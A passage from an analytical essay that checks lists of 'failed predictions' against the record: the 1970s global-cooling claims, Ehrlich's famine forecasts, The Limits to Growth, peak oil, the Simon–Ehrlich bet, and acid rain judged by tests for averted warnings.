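Official assessments show what every member of a panel could accept, because the panel has to agree on a text. But a panel is small, and its sponsor chooses the question. In 1965 a committee advising President Johnson warned that carbon dioxide could cause "measurable and perhaps marked" climate change by 2000. The National Science Board's 1972 report, which Schlesinger and Inhofe quoted without its reference to 20,000 years, described both warming and cooling influences. A 1975 National Academy of Sciences report said that the basic questions were largely unanswered.

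In July 1979 the Academy's research council convened a group of experts led by the climate modeller Jule Charney. The group estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and its report does not mention cooling, aerosols or an ice age. The more realistic versions of the models it relied on gave 2 to 3.5°C, which Science Feedback compares with a recent estimate of 2.6 to 3.9°C.

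Peterson and colleagues conclude from the Charney report that the expert consensus in the 1970s did not predict cooling. That holds for 1979, but a report from that year is weak evidence about the start of the decade.

A 1974 CIA report also supports the other side. It describes a growing consensus among leading climatologists that the world was in a cooling trend. The report's next sentence, about the future, is conditional and begins with "if it continues". Intelligence analysts worried about grain supplies wrote the report, and they were describing a trend that Mitchell had measured.

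### What the newspapers printed

Most people who remember the ice-age scare remember the press coverage. Newsweek's *The Cooling World* (1975), a one-page story by Peter Gwynne, reported "ominous signs" that weather patterns were changing and warned that food output could start to fall in perhaps ten years. Gwynne wrote that meteorologists were "almost unanimous" that the trend would reduce farm productivity for the rest of the century, though he said in the same paragraph that they disagreed about its cause and extent. He quoted or cited four scientists by name, and none of them forecast the temperature. Three described the recent cooling, and the fourth discussed farming's sensitivity to weather.

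In *My 1975 'Cooling World' Story Doesn't Make Today's Climate Scientists Wrong* (Inside Science, 2014), Gwynne looked back at the story. He stood by part of it, since some scientists had published good reasons to think the climate was cooling. But he admitted that climate science did not support his link between cooling and tornadoes, and that his forecast about food had "scant research to back it". The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt told him that articles of the period had conflated the temperature record, pollution, and the timing of the ice ages.

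In 1975 the New York Times printed opposite headlines on two articles by the same reporter, Walter Sullivan. The 21 May headline was "Scientists Ask Why World Climate Is Changing; Major Cooling May Be Ahead". The archive entry, as reproduced in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A stroll through the New York Times Archives*, also includes the stronger phrase "a Major Cooling Widely Considered to Be Inevitable". Later that year came "Warming Trend Seen in Climate; Two Articles Counter View That Cold Period Is Due". Someone listing failed predictions who quotes only the May headline would be quoting accurately but still misleading readers. The later headline does give that person's case a little support, because Sullivan's editors evidently assumed that readers had heard a cold period was due.

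Magazine articles were often more cautious than their titles. Science Digest's "Brace yourself for another Ice Age" (1973) explained that "soon" meant somewhere between two centuries and 2,000 years. In TIME's 1974 ice-age story, the only scientist named as making a projection thought the cooling might be temporary. In Science News's *Cooling climate 'consensus' of 1970s never was*, the climatologist Richard Somerville said that most of his colleagues had long felt that the idea of cooling was common in the media but not in the journals. He was speaking three decades later, so the journals themselves are better evidence.

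### The recounts

Critics of the 2008 survey searched the journals and counted far more cooling papers. Richard (2020), in *Massive Cover-up Exposed*, a repost of his 2016 article for the blog NoTricksZone, lists 285 papers from the 1960s to the 1980s as proof of a "robust" cooling consensus. McFarlane (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Consensus was not a Myth*, was more careful. He combined Richard's list with that of Peterson and colleagues, removed many of Richard's papers as irrelevant, and kept to the years 1965 to 1979. He classified 86 of the remaining 190 papers as cooling, 58 as neutral and 46 as warming. Excluding the neutral papers, 65% were cooling, and 85% were for the years 1968 to 1976.

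David Kirtley, who writes for the website Skeptical Science, answered Richard in two parts. His main objection, in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use* (2018), is that Richard counted papers about cooling that had already happened, whereas Peterson and colleagues had asked what scientists expected. Richard held that the scare was mainly about the cooling under way, but only papers that forecast cooling could belong on a list of failed predictions.

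One paper on Richard's list mentions that armadillos had retreated south through Kansas after some cold winters, and makes no prediction about the future. The meteorologist Hurd Willett asked in 1974 whether recent changes meant an ice age was imminent, and Kirtley quotes his answer, "an emphatic NO". Another paper, from 1984, is about the shrinking gap between day and night temperatures, which its authors thought might be a sign of greenhouse warming. Kirtley also found three papers listed twice. About a quarter of the papers in the 2008 survey reappear on Richard's list, all classified as cooling papers, and Richard added no warming or neutral papers.

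Kirtley's reply doesn't cover the better recount, which McFarlane published six months later, and most of his examples come from the 35 papers that Richard chose to highlight. McFarlane printed tables of the papers he relabelled, so readers can work out where his total comes from. Under his labels, 14 of the 71 papers in the 2008 survey are cooling papers, up from 7. The other 72 cooling papers in his total are among the 119 papers he added, of which only eight or nine are warming papers.

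The additions explain most of the gap, and nearly all of them came from Richard. McFarlane reports that his own search of the journals found just two papers that were on neither list. Richard had been collecting papers that reported cooling or played down carbon dioxide, so a warming paper that Peterson and colleagues had missed had little chance of getting into the combined total. McFarlane calls the larger sample more accurate, but extra cases don't improve accuracy if they come from someone who was looking for one answer. The search terms McFarlane names include "aerosol", "ice-age" and "deterioration", but not "carbon dioxide" or "greenhouse".

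His rules also differ from those of Peterson and colleagues. He included papers on the haze from a future fleet of 500 supersonic airliners, which nobody built, while they excluded such papers. He also counted 30 papers that mention a new ice age or a return of the colder centuries before 1900, on time scales from a few decades to several millennia, whereas they stopped at about a century. He classed a paper as cooling if its author expected the climate of the 1940s to 1960s to continue or cooling to begin.

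Two papers show how much the labels depend on who applies them. In a two-page paper of 1970, George Benton described the cooling since 1940, attributed a good part of it to volcanoes, and calculated that carbon dioxide would add about 0.6°C by 2000 if it kept rising. Peterson and colleagues classified the paper as warming, Richard as cooling and McFarlane as neutral. McFarlane's label is easy to defend, but his treatment of a 1979 paper by the astronomer Carl Sagan and colleagues is harder to follow. Sagan's group estimated that changes in land use might cool the Earth by 1°C by the end of the 21st century, "at least partially compensating" for greenhouse warming. McFarlane moved the paper from neutral to cooling, though a partial offset still leaves the world warmer.

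A scientist could describe the recent cooling without forecasting more of it. Broecker's "Climatic Change" (1975) argues that, if man-made dust is unimportant, "the present cooling trend" will give way to pronounced warming within a decade or so.

The critics are right on some points. Kirtley accepts that Peterson and colleagues missed a 1972 paper in which George Kukla, co-author of the letter to Nixon, wrote that global temperature might drop by about 1°C in the next hundred years. McFarlane found 19 more papers in Quaternary Research, a journal that published much of the work on ice ages, and classified 15 of them as cooling. Peterson and colleagues had included one paper from that journal. Many of the 19 may be about changes over millennia, but a second survey should search the journal and apply the time limit openly.

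The critics' strongest evidence comes from Stewart and Glantz, who had no stake in the later quarrel. They wrote in 1985 that "one could effectively argue" that the prevailing view in the early 1970s was of a move towards a new ice age. According to Kirtley, Richard dropped the hedge and reported that this was the prevailing view. Even with the hedge, the statement counts against the idea that the press invented the whole thing. But earlier in the same article, Stewart and Glantz describe a raging debate in the journals in which each side could find selective evidence, and they don't count how many were on each side.

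### Scoring the claim

Even if McFarlane labeled every paper correctly, cooling papers make up 86 of 190, or 45%, which is not the large majority that a consensus requires. He reaches 65% and 85% by dropping the neutral papers, but an author who declines to choose, or writes that nobody knows enough, is evidence against a consensus. Counting neutral papers also lowers Peterson and colleagues' figure for warming from 86% to 62%, which is still more than enough to disprove a consensus on cooling, as they had set out to do.

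Both counts of the literature contradict the claim that experts expected an ice age, and the poll and the official assessments don't support it. A small number of scientists did worry about cooling, and each belongs on the coding sheet under his own name. Bryson's group kept insisting that haze would outweigh carbon dioxide, and was wrong. Rasool and Schneider's entry should record a conditional warning whose condition was never met, with Schneider's correction noted beside it. Kukla called his own extrapolation somewhat speculative, and the hundred years it covers end in 2072. By 2000 the world was already 0.3 to 0.5°C warmer than in the 1970s.

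## Overpopulation, famine and running out of resources

The ice-age scare rested on a small number of papers. The famine forecasts of the late 1960s had much wider support, including from the American president's science advisers, and the forecasters gave dates. This episode should be the strongest candidate for a case where experts as a group predicted a catastrophe that never came.

Paul Ehrlich, the best-known forecaster, died on 13 March 2026, and his obituaries reopened the argument over his predictions. The New York Times called them "premature". The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* objects that most were wrong, which is fair for the dated ones, since a famine forecast for the 1970s can't come true later. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, calls the warnings overstated but plausible at the time. Whether they were plausible depends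 on what other people who studied population and food were saying.

### What Ehrlich and the Paddocks forecast

Ehrlich was an eminent scientist in another field. Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) describes a career spent mostly on butterflies, birds and how plants and insects evolve together. He and his wife Anne drafted *The Population Bomb* from his lecture notes in about three weeks.

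He later complained that people kept quoting his scenarios as predictions. The complaint is justified for the book's detailed stories of famine and war, which he had told readers were "just possibilities, not predictions". But Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, which reports the complaint, also collects statements he made without an "if" or "might". The table sorts the main ones.

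| When and where | Claim | How he put it | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968, *The Population Bomb*, prologue | Hundreds of millions starve and the world death rate rises substantially | Certain, "in spite of any crash programs" | 1970s | Did not happen |
| 1968, the same book | Stories of famine, war and collapse | Scenarios | Various | Not predictions |
| 1969, magazine article | Most victims of history's greatest cataclysm are already born | Certain | No date | Cannot be scored |
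| Around 1970, in Britain | England no longer exists | Even odds | 2000 | Did not happen |
| April 1970, Mademoiselle | At least 100 to 200 million people a year starve to death | Certain | 1980 | Did not happen |
| 1970, CBS News | The planet can no longer support humanity | Certain | 1985 | Did not happen |

The wording of the first entry changed. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* gives the 1968 text, which predicts famines in the 1970s, while Reason's *Paul Ehrlich Sounds the Trump of Doom Again* quotes a later version that says "1970s and 1980s". A checker should score the first version and note that Ehrlich extended the deadline. The remark about England has also changed in retelling. Kovarik places it in the book, and the Examiner says Ehrlich called England's disappearance likely. In the version New Scientist printed in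 1971, he would take "even money" on it, a 50% chance.

The brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, had published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They too treated mass famine as certain and asked only which countries the United States should feed when it came. They proposed sorting them as army surgeons sort the wounded, and put India, Egypt and Haiti among those that food aid could not save.

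### What demographers, economists and official panels expected

In 1963 a National Academy of Sciences panel published a report on world population. It calculated that at 2% growth a year, the world's three billion people would become more than 150 billion within two centuries, so either birth rates had to fall or death rates had to rise. The panel was fairly calm about food. In one chapter, *World Population Problems*, it expected India's population to double from 450 to 900 million in 25 or 30 years if the birth rate didn't fall, but reported that agricultural experts thought India could double its farm output in 20 to 25 years. It thought economic output could probably stay ahead of population "for a generation at least".

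India's population passed 900 million in the early 1990s, about 30 years later, and its grain harvest grew from about 80 million tonnes in 1963–64 to about 170 million in 1988–89. The panel mainly worried that a country with so many children to feed and teach would have little left to invest and would stay poor. It recommended voluntary family planning, research and training.

Four years later, alarm had grown. In January 1967 Johnson told Congress that, after peace, the greatest challenge to the human family was "the race between food supply and population increase", as *The War Against Hunger* quotes him. In June his science advisers finished a three-volume report, *The World Food Problem*. Donald Hornig sent Johnson an advance copy with a note, *Letter From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1967), that gives the report's four basic conclusions. Among them were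 that the food problem was so large that mastering it would take an effort "unprecedented in human history", that solving it after 1985 required population programmes to start at once, and that the food supply was critical for the immediate future. None of the four is a forecast of famine in a given year. Science News soon added a time limit in a headline, *World Food Supply Faces 20-Year Deadline* (1967).

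In the talk *World Food*, Schmitt (1970), a researcher who had worked through all three volumes, places the advisers in a "realistic middle ground" between Ehrlich and the Paddocks and the many food specialists who were optimists. The advisers had found that the world had more than twice as much potentially arable land as farmers were using. They had also calculated that 22 poor countries, where production of beef, maize and rice had grown by about 0.3% a year between 1935 and 1962, would need growth of about 4% a year for two decades to meet even minimum nutritional targets.

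Schmitt also mentions a projection by the US Department of Agriculture that put worldwide famine in the 1980s. The Paddocks and Ehrlich had moved the date up to 1975, arguing that harvests were growing more slowly, and population faster, than the department assumed. Schmitt is paraphrasing, so the checker would want to see the department's own sentence, with its conditions, before counting the projection. As it stands, it is the best support the list-makers have, because it suggests that Ehrlich and at least one government department disagreed about when the famine would come.

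Demographers were less worried about food but just as worried about growth. Preston (1970), in *World Population*, wrote that "little disagreement remains" that growth at the current rate was undesirable, but he argued against using starvation as the reason. If the population problem were a food problem, he argued, a breakthrough in farming would let everybody forget about it, but the economic burden of rapid growth would remain. He cited an estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that better use of fertiliser alone could raise world food production by 50%. However, the FAO had also found in 1967 that 20% of people in poor countries were short of calories and 60% were short of protein.

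The strongest testimony against this reading comes from the economist Kelley (1986), a critic of the alarm. In *The Population Explosion*, he recalled that India had once been "considered a basket case", that mass starvation there was "the general prediction", and that scholars who doubted the alarm were tolerated at best. The doubters had little evidence, partly because researchers took the harm of population growth for granted and studied what caused the growth. In 1971 the National Academy of Sciences published a second report, *Rapid Population Growth*, which by Kelley's account found virtually no benefit in larger populations and about 16 reasons to want smaller ones. A third report, in 1986, judged the harm to development real but moderate.

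Kelley (1999), in *The Population Debate in Historical Perspective*, thinks that economists' views had changed less than it seemed, and that after 1985 governments listened more to economists and less to biologists and other demographers. If he is right, what experts believed in 1970 depended heavily on their field. He adds that the 1971 report was "badly flawed in its presentation".

Harvests failed in several regions in 1972–74 and grain prices soared, which tested the forecasts. Specialists again disagreed, and some thought demand had begun to exceed what the world's farmers could produce. A United Nations study and one by the Department of Agriculture projected that food output would stay slightly ahead of population, with critical shortages in particular places and years, and that is roughly what happened.

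A large majority of the people working on population in the 1960s agreed that it was growing too fast and that poor countries would suffer as a result. Many of them feared famine in the 1970s or 1980s if farming didn't improve quickly. None of the official conclusions included the opening claim of Ehrlich's book, that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did. Someone listing failed predictions can fairly say that experts were too gloomy about food, but not that they shared Ehrlich's forecast.

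### Did Ehrlich's message become a consensus?

Ehrlich later said that the rest of the scientific community had come to agree with him. In an interview with the American public radio network PRI (2007), he said that 58 academies of science had declared in 1993 that "if we don't change our ways, we're doomed", and that 1,500 leading scientists had said exactly the same thing.

The academies' statement does not predict doom. IAP (1994), the academies' international network, reproduces it with the signatories. The academies called for zero population growth "within the lifetime of our children", voluntary family planning and an end to coercive practices. They listed food shortages among many signs of strain on nature but did not forecast famine. They also wrote that food production had declined relative to population over the previous decade, which was true of grain per person but not of food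 as a whole.

Fifty-eight academies is still a large number, so it matters how the organisers got them to agree. *The Population Summit*, an editorial on the New Delhi meeting that produced the statement, explains that the aim was to remove scientific dissent "so far as possible" before a UN conference in Cairo the next year. Some dissent remained. *Not merely a numbers game*, Down To Earth's report from the meeting, describes delegates who thought consumption in rich countries was the bigger problem, and an African delegation that issued its own statement. The African Academy of Sciences was one of the fifteen academies that organised the meeting, but it is not among the signatories, although the national academies of Ghana, Kenya and Uganda are.

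The scientists' letter is weaker evidence of what a field believed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (1994) explains that the Union wrote the text and then sent it to senior scientists "in an effort to demonstrate consensus". More than 1,600 people in 70 countries signed, but we can't tell what share of recipients that was without knowing how many declined.

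In *Demography and Policy*, published the year after the radio interview, Ehrlich himself complained that demographers had almost no appreciation of what population and consumption were doing to the planet. If the people who study population for a living didn't share his message, there was no near consensus on it. The academies did agree, and 105 of them repeated in *Tackle rising population, consumption* (2012), that population growth and wasteful consumption together were among the world's greatest challenges, but that is a much milder claim than the one in the 1968 prologue.

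He defended the prologue too. When the interviewer read him the line about having lost the battle to feed humanity, he called it "perfectly correct", because about a billion people still didn't get enough food. But chronic hunger existed before he wrote, and he had predicted famine deaths on a new scale. The share of people who are hungry has also fallen, from about one in four in 1968 to about one in ten half a century later, according to FAO figures cited by Smithsonian magazine.

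### Population, harvests and deaths

The population forecasts were good. The UN's middle projection was nearly 4 billion people by 1975 and over 6 billion by 2000, according to a 1963 newspaper article in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. The actual figures were about 4.1 and 6.1 billion. Preston reports that the UN's low projection for 2000 was 5.4 billion, and that its projection assuming constant birth and death rates was 6.8 billion. The actual figure was about halfway between the two.

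The mass famine Ehrlich predicted did not follow. Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia all had major famines in the 1970s, but Stephen Devereux, a British economist whose count Smithsonian magazine uses, put deaths from starvation that decade at four to five million, most of them the result of war. That is at most half a million a year. Ehrlich had told Mademoiselle to expect at least 100 to 200 million a year, at least 200 times as many. His lower figure was about twice the number of people who died of all causes in 1970.

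Famines in the 1970s were also no worse than in the decades around them. Government policy caused China's famine of 1959–61, which killed between 15 and 45 million people. The worst famine of the 1980s killed 600,000 to a million people in Ethiopia, and famines in Sudan and Mozambique together killed several hundred thousand more. The worst famine of the 1990s was in North Korea, where estimates range from a few hundred thousand deaths to about three million. The world death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, despite the prediction that nothing could stop it from rising.

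Larger harvests made the difference. Plant breeders had produced short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain when farmers gave them fertiliser and water. World cereal yields rose from about 1.4 tonnes a hectare in the early 1960s to about 2.2 in 1980 and over 4 by 2020. It's fair to ask whether Ehrlich could have foreseen this Green Revolution.

He could have seen much of it. Norman Borlaug had been breeding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s. Mexico had once imported half its grain, but by 1963 it was exporting wheat, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why Didn't the First Earth Day's Predictions Come True?* India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest, which had never exceeded 12.3 million tonnes, reached 16.5 million in 1968 and 20 million in 1970. William Gaud, the head of the American aid agency, named the Green Revolution in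 a speech in March 1968, two months before *The Population Bomb* came out.

At the time, it was unclear what one good harvest meant. India had just had two years of severe drought, and Schmitt credited its recovery to a better monsoon. Borlaug himself told his Nobel audience in 1970 that the new crops had only won "a breathing space" and that population growth still had to slow. That uncertainty was a reason to give a range of outcomes, but Ehrlich gave fifteen years when he appeared on CBS that year.

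This could partly be an averted prediction, if the warning in question is the older and quieter one. Mexico's government and the Rockefeller Foundation began the breeding work because they feared food shortages, and the presidential advisers of 1967 asked for a great effort in farming, some of which governments made. Nobody can say how many people would have starved without the new seeds. Ehrlich can't claim the credit, because the seeds were already planted when he published and he had written that no crash programme would help. A forecaster who says that action is useless has made an unconditional prediction, which fails if action works. The Paddocks' case is worse, because if the US government had taken their advice and stopped sending grain to India, it might have caused the famine they predicted.

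### What the alarm cost

*The Population Bomb* has a short chapter called "What If I'm Wrong?", in which Ehrlich (1968) answers that "people will still be better fed, better housed, and happier". On this view, a false alarm about population would do no harm, so the world could act without being sure the warning was right.

Governments and aid organisations acted on warnings like his, and people suffered as a result. Smithsonian magazine describes health workers in Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and elsewhere whose pay depended on how many contraceptive coils they inserted. In the 1970s and 1980s many Indian states made sterilisation a condition for water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and teachers could expel children whose parents had refused. According to the magazine, India carried out more than eight million sterilisations in 1975 alone. Robert McNamara, then head of the World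 Bank, said that India was "at long last" dealing with its population problem. In China the one-child policy led to millions of forced sterilisations and possibly 100 million coerced abortions.

It is hard to say how much responsibility Ehrlich bears for this. India's family planning programme was older than his book. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced the Chinese policy largely to a missile scientist, Song Jian, who encountered European computer models of population and resources at a 1978 conference. Ehrlich didn't call for the brutality, but he did write that population control should come "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and he wanted Washington to press other governments to run vasectomy campaigns.

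The policies don't explain why the predicted famine didn't happen either. A child whose birth Indian officials prevented in 1976 would have eaten very little by 1980, so no such programme could have saved hundreds of millions of people from starving in the 1970s. In China, the average number of births per woman had already fallen from almost six to under three in the decade before the one-child policy began. In 1993 the academies, which shared Ehrlich's goal of ending population growth, listed removing coercion among the necessary steps.

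### *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known model in the same family as Song's is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book in 1972 for the Club of Rome, a European think tank. People who list failed predictions often accuse them of saying that the world would run out of oil, gold and other materials before 2000.

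World3 follows five quantities for the world as a whole from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital, food, pollution and the remaining stock of non-renewable resources. At each step the model computes how each quantity changes the others. Society divides factory output between new factories, farms, services and the extraction of raw materials. More output per person first lowers the death rate and later the birth rate. Pollution harms crops and health after a delay.

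In the "standard run", where people go on behaving as they had up to 1970, growth stops because industry uses up the richest deposits, so each further tonne of material takes more machinery to extract. That leaves less output for building new factories, until construction no longer keeps up with wear. Industry then shrinks, and farming shrinks with it because it depends on industry for fertiliser and fuel. Population responds slowly, so it keeps rising for a while, then falls as food and health services fail. The run shows no collapse before 2000, and Graham Turner, an Australian physicist who has studied the model's output closely, reads industrial output per person as turning down in about 2015 and population in about 2030.

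Meadows and her colleagues wrote in 1972 that if existing trends continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072. They also wrote that it was "possible to alter these growth trends". Kelley, usually a careful critic, misreported this in 1986 when he told an audience that they had said almost nothing could be done.

The early dates come from a different part of the book, a table of how long known reserves would last. A reserve is the part of a mineral that companies have located and can extract profitably at today's prices, so it grows when they explore or when prices rise. The simplest estimate divides the reserve by one year's use. For oil this gave 31 years. Meadows and her colleagues then let use grow every year. If it starts at C and grows at a rate r, total use after t years is C(e^(rt) − 1)/r. Setting that equal to a reserve of s years' supply gives

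t = ln(1 + rs)/r.

If reserves equal 31 years of current use (s = 31) and use grows 3.9% a year (r = 3.9%), oil would last 20 years, to 1992. The same formula gives 9 years for gold, to 1981, and 21 for copper, to 1993. The lists of failed predictions give these dates.

The next column of the table repeats the calculation with five times the known reserves, and gives 50 years for oil, 29 for gold and 48 for copper. Critics who quote the shorter figures leave that column out. The book also warns that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors, and its standard run doesn't use these calculations. It starts from enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. So the charge misrepresents what the book predicted. But Meadows and her colleagues printed numbers that readers would take as forecasts of when each resource would run out, and known reserves were always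 a bad guide to that. Oil companies knew of about 455 billion barrels in 1970. The world has since burned more than twice that, and proven reserves are now about 1.7 trillion barrels.

Several researchers have compared the model with what happened. Turner found in 2008 that the data for 1970 to 2000 followed the standard run more closely than runs in which technology or deliberate restraint solved the problem. In 2021, Gaya Herrington used later data and found that two other runs matched best. One starts with twice the resources and ends in collapse through pollution, and the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's parameters to fit the record better and again found overshoot and collapse, with peaks that were higher and came a few years later.

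These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the runs hardly differ until about 2020. Agreement up to then mostly confirms that population and industry kept growing. The downturn, the part of the model that matters, is only now due to begin. World industrial output per person was still rising in the early 2020s, so the downturn in the original standard run looks several years too early. That is a reason to have less confidence in that run, and the recalibrated version should face the same check in the 2030s.

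Economists objected to how modellers of this school worked. In 1973 William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize, criticised the model's predecessor, which Jay Forrester had built at the same university. He complained that none of its relationships came from actual data, and showed that allowing for steady technical progress could remove the collapse. Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had tested single relationships in isolation against data in which everything else was changing too. In 1992 Nordhaus criticised the book's sequel and estimated that scarce resources and pollution slowed growth by roughly a quarter to a third of a percentage point a year. Kelley says such a model predicts doom if one simply assumes that nobody conserves, substitutes or invents anything when resources become scarce. He concedes that the economists' happier pattern "may not hold into the infinite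 future".

### Oil

Many lists of failed predictions include President Jimmy Carter's statement, in a television address on 18 April 1977, that the world could use up all its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s. In the same sentence, he said this could happen if consumption could keep rising by 5% a year, as it had in the past.

Consumption rose by less than 1% a year between 1977 and 1990, largely because oil prices more than doubled after the Iranian revolution. Carter's prediction assumed 5% growth, so it can't be counted as a failed prediction. But his date was several years too early even on that assumption. Proven reserves were then roughly 600 to 650 billion barrels and the world used about 22 billion a year, so at 5% growth the formula above gives about 17 years, or until the mid-1990s. He also treated reserves as a fixed stock.

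Peak oil theory is more careful, because it concerns when production starts to fall, which happens long before the oil runs out. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that American output would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, a striking success for a dated forecast, and this gave his followers great confidence. Two of them, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, wrote in Scientific American in 1998 that the world's conventional oil production would begin to decline before 2010. Conventional output flattened from about 2005, but high prices made fracking profitable, which opened up oil the forecast had left out. World production kept climbing, and in 2018 the United States passed its 1970 record. The coding sheet treats Campbell and Laherrère's forecast as one about conventional oil, on which it was only a little too gloomy, though a compiler may list them as wrong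 about the supply of oil.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich accepted and picked $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay any rise in the inflation-adjusted price of the same quantities by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay any fall. The population grew by about 800 million over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576.07, as the $1,000 basket had lost more than half its value.

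Simon reasoned that scarcity raises prices and that high prices lead people to look for more supply or for substitutes. Some of that happened, as investors opened new copper production and telephone companies began replacing copper wire with optical fibre. But the price of tin fell partly because an international cartel collapsed, which had nothing to do with ingenuity.

The decade also favored Simon. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet in 2010 for every ten-year window since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won a little over 60% of them. Kovarik goes too far, though, when he writes that the metals' prices also rose during the 1990s. Copper, for example, cost less in 2000 than in 1990 even before adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich would have won in the following decade, when China's building boom pushed prices up.

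The result over a single period is therefore weak evidence of who was right in general, and the price of tungsten does not measure famine. The bet does show that Ehrlich was willing to make a forecast with a date, a measure and a penalty, which few people who predict disaster do, and that he lost on terms he had chosen. In 1995 he and Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who had corrected his own paper on global cooling, offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and farmland per person. Simon turned it down because he wanted to bet on how well people lived.

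## Telling a mistaken warning from an averted one: acid rain, ozone and the year 2000 bug

The evidence about prevention is better for acid rain, the ozone layer and the year 2000 computer bug than for the new wheat, because researchers recorded what happened and, in each case, some places did little or acted late. The Competitive Enterprise Institute lists acid rain and ozone loss among failed predictions, while many people who worked on the remedies describe all three as disasters they prevented. The disagreement persists partly because each warning combined several claims, some right and others badly wrong.

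### Four tests

It is easy to say that a disaster was averted. In December 1954 a small group near Chicago sat up all night waiting for a flood that their leader, Dorothy Martin, had foretold. When no flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. Anyone whose prediction has failed can say something similar, so the claim deserves credit only if the evidence could have gone against it. A checker can apply four tests:

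1. *Mechanism.* Researchers confirmed, by measurement or experiment, that the cause can produce the harm.
2. *Remedy.* People reduced the cause on a scale large enough to matter, and did so before the harm was due.
3. *Comparison.* Harm appeared in places where people did not act, or in the years before they acted.
4. *Untreated world.* A model that reproduces the known record shows the harm arriving if nobody had acted.

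Martin's flood prediction fails all four tests. She had no mechanism for the flood, and no flood reached either the people who kept the vigil or those who slept through the night.

A claim that passes every test counts as averted, and one that fails the first is a false alarm. The comparison is usually the most useful test for the cases in between. If countries that ignored a warning did as well as countries that spent heavily on it, the forecast exaggerated the danger, even if the mechanism was real. The model test is the easiest to pass unfairly, because the modellers choose how fast the cause would have grown, and because in reality people would have reacted once they saw the damage. Where there is no evidence on a test, the checker should write "unknown" and not count it for either side.

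Warnings about pollution are more likely than warnings about shortages to have helped prevent the harm they predicted. The historian Paul Sabin told Smithsonian magazine that the alarm around the first Earth Day affected pollution control but not the production of energy and minerals. As Simon argued, high prices push companies to relieve a shortage even without a warning. Dirty air costs the polluter nothing, so somebody usually has to raise the alarm before it gets cleaner. In the late 1970s, 88% of American children had raised levels of lead in their blood. After the government phased out leaded petrol, the share fell below 1%.

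### Acid rain and lakes

Power stations, smelters and cars give off sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which turn into acids in the air and can fall in rain hundreds of kilometres away. According to a National Academies report from the early 1980s, total American emissions of sulphur dioxide rose between 1960 and 1970 while concentrations in cities fell. Power companies had built taller chimneys, often further from towns, so the countryside received more of the pollution.

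The pH scale measures acidity. On it, 7 is neutral and each step down means ten times more acid. Biologists knew by about 1980 that species begin to disappear from a lake when its pH drops below 6, and that fisheries suffer badly below 5 and collapse below 4.8. The lakes most at risk lie on granite under thin soil, which can neutralise little acid. In 1975 Carl Schofield, a fisheries biologist at Cornell University, surveyed the high-altitude lakes of the Adirondack Mountains in New York State. About half had a pH below 5, and nine in ten of those had no fish. In the 1930s only about 4% of the lakes had been that acidic.

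A Canadian team led by David Schindler deliberately acidified a healthy lake because surveys of lakes downwind of industry couldn't prove that acid had killed the fish there. Over eight years, the team lowered the pH of a small lake in Ontario from 6.8 to 5.0. Fish stopped reproducing and the crustaceans on the lake bed vanished, as the surveys had suggested.

In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which spent ten years and $500 million studying how widespread the damage was. Its interim assessment, published in September 1987, found few acidified lakes and expected no significant further acidification in the north-east. Science magazine's news item, *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism*, summed up the impression as "there is not much to worry about". The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed* described attacks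 from environmentalists and noted that the conclusion suited the Reagan administration. Critics also objected that NAPAP had counted only lakes below about pH 5, although species start to disappear at pH 6.

NAPAP's final report of 1990 annoyed both sides, as Reason's *No Pap* (1990) observed. It found that industrial pollution had caused most of the acidification, which the coal and power companies had disputed, but also that only 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic. The 4% is an average over several regions, and in the Adirondacks about one lake in seven was acidic.

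Congress passed a law the same year that capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and let their owners trade permits. By 2009 the stations covered were emitting about two-thirds less sulphur dioxide than in 1980. According to EPOnline's *Acid Rain Study Show Substantial Decreases* (2012), the effects that NAPAP (2011) reported to Congress included better water in many acid-sensitive lakes and streams. The Environmental Protection Agency had estimated in 2003 that in three of the five regions it studied, a quarter to a third of the formerly acidic waters were no longer acidic. Fish have returned more slowly than the water chemistry has improved, partly because soils that lost calcium to the acid take decades to regain it.

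The claim that acid rain was killing lakes easily passes the first and third tests. It fails the second because many lakes had already lost their fish when Congress acted, and it does poorly on the fourth because NAPAP expected untreated lakes in the north-east to stay about as acidic as they were. The law did more to repair existing damage than to prevent a future disaster. But it is wrong to list "acid rain kills life in lakes" as a failed prediction, since it described something that had already happened.

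### Dying forests

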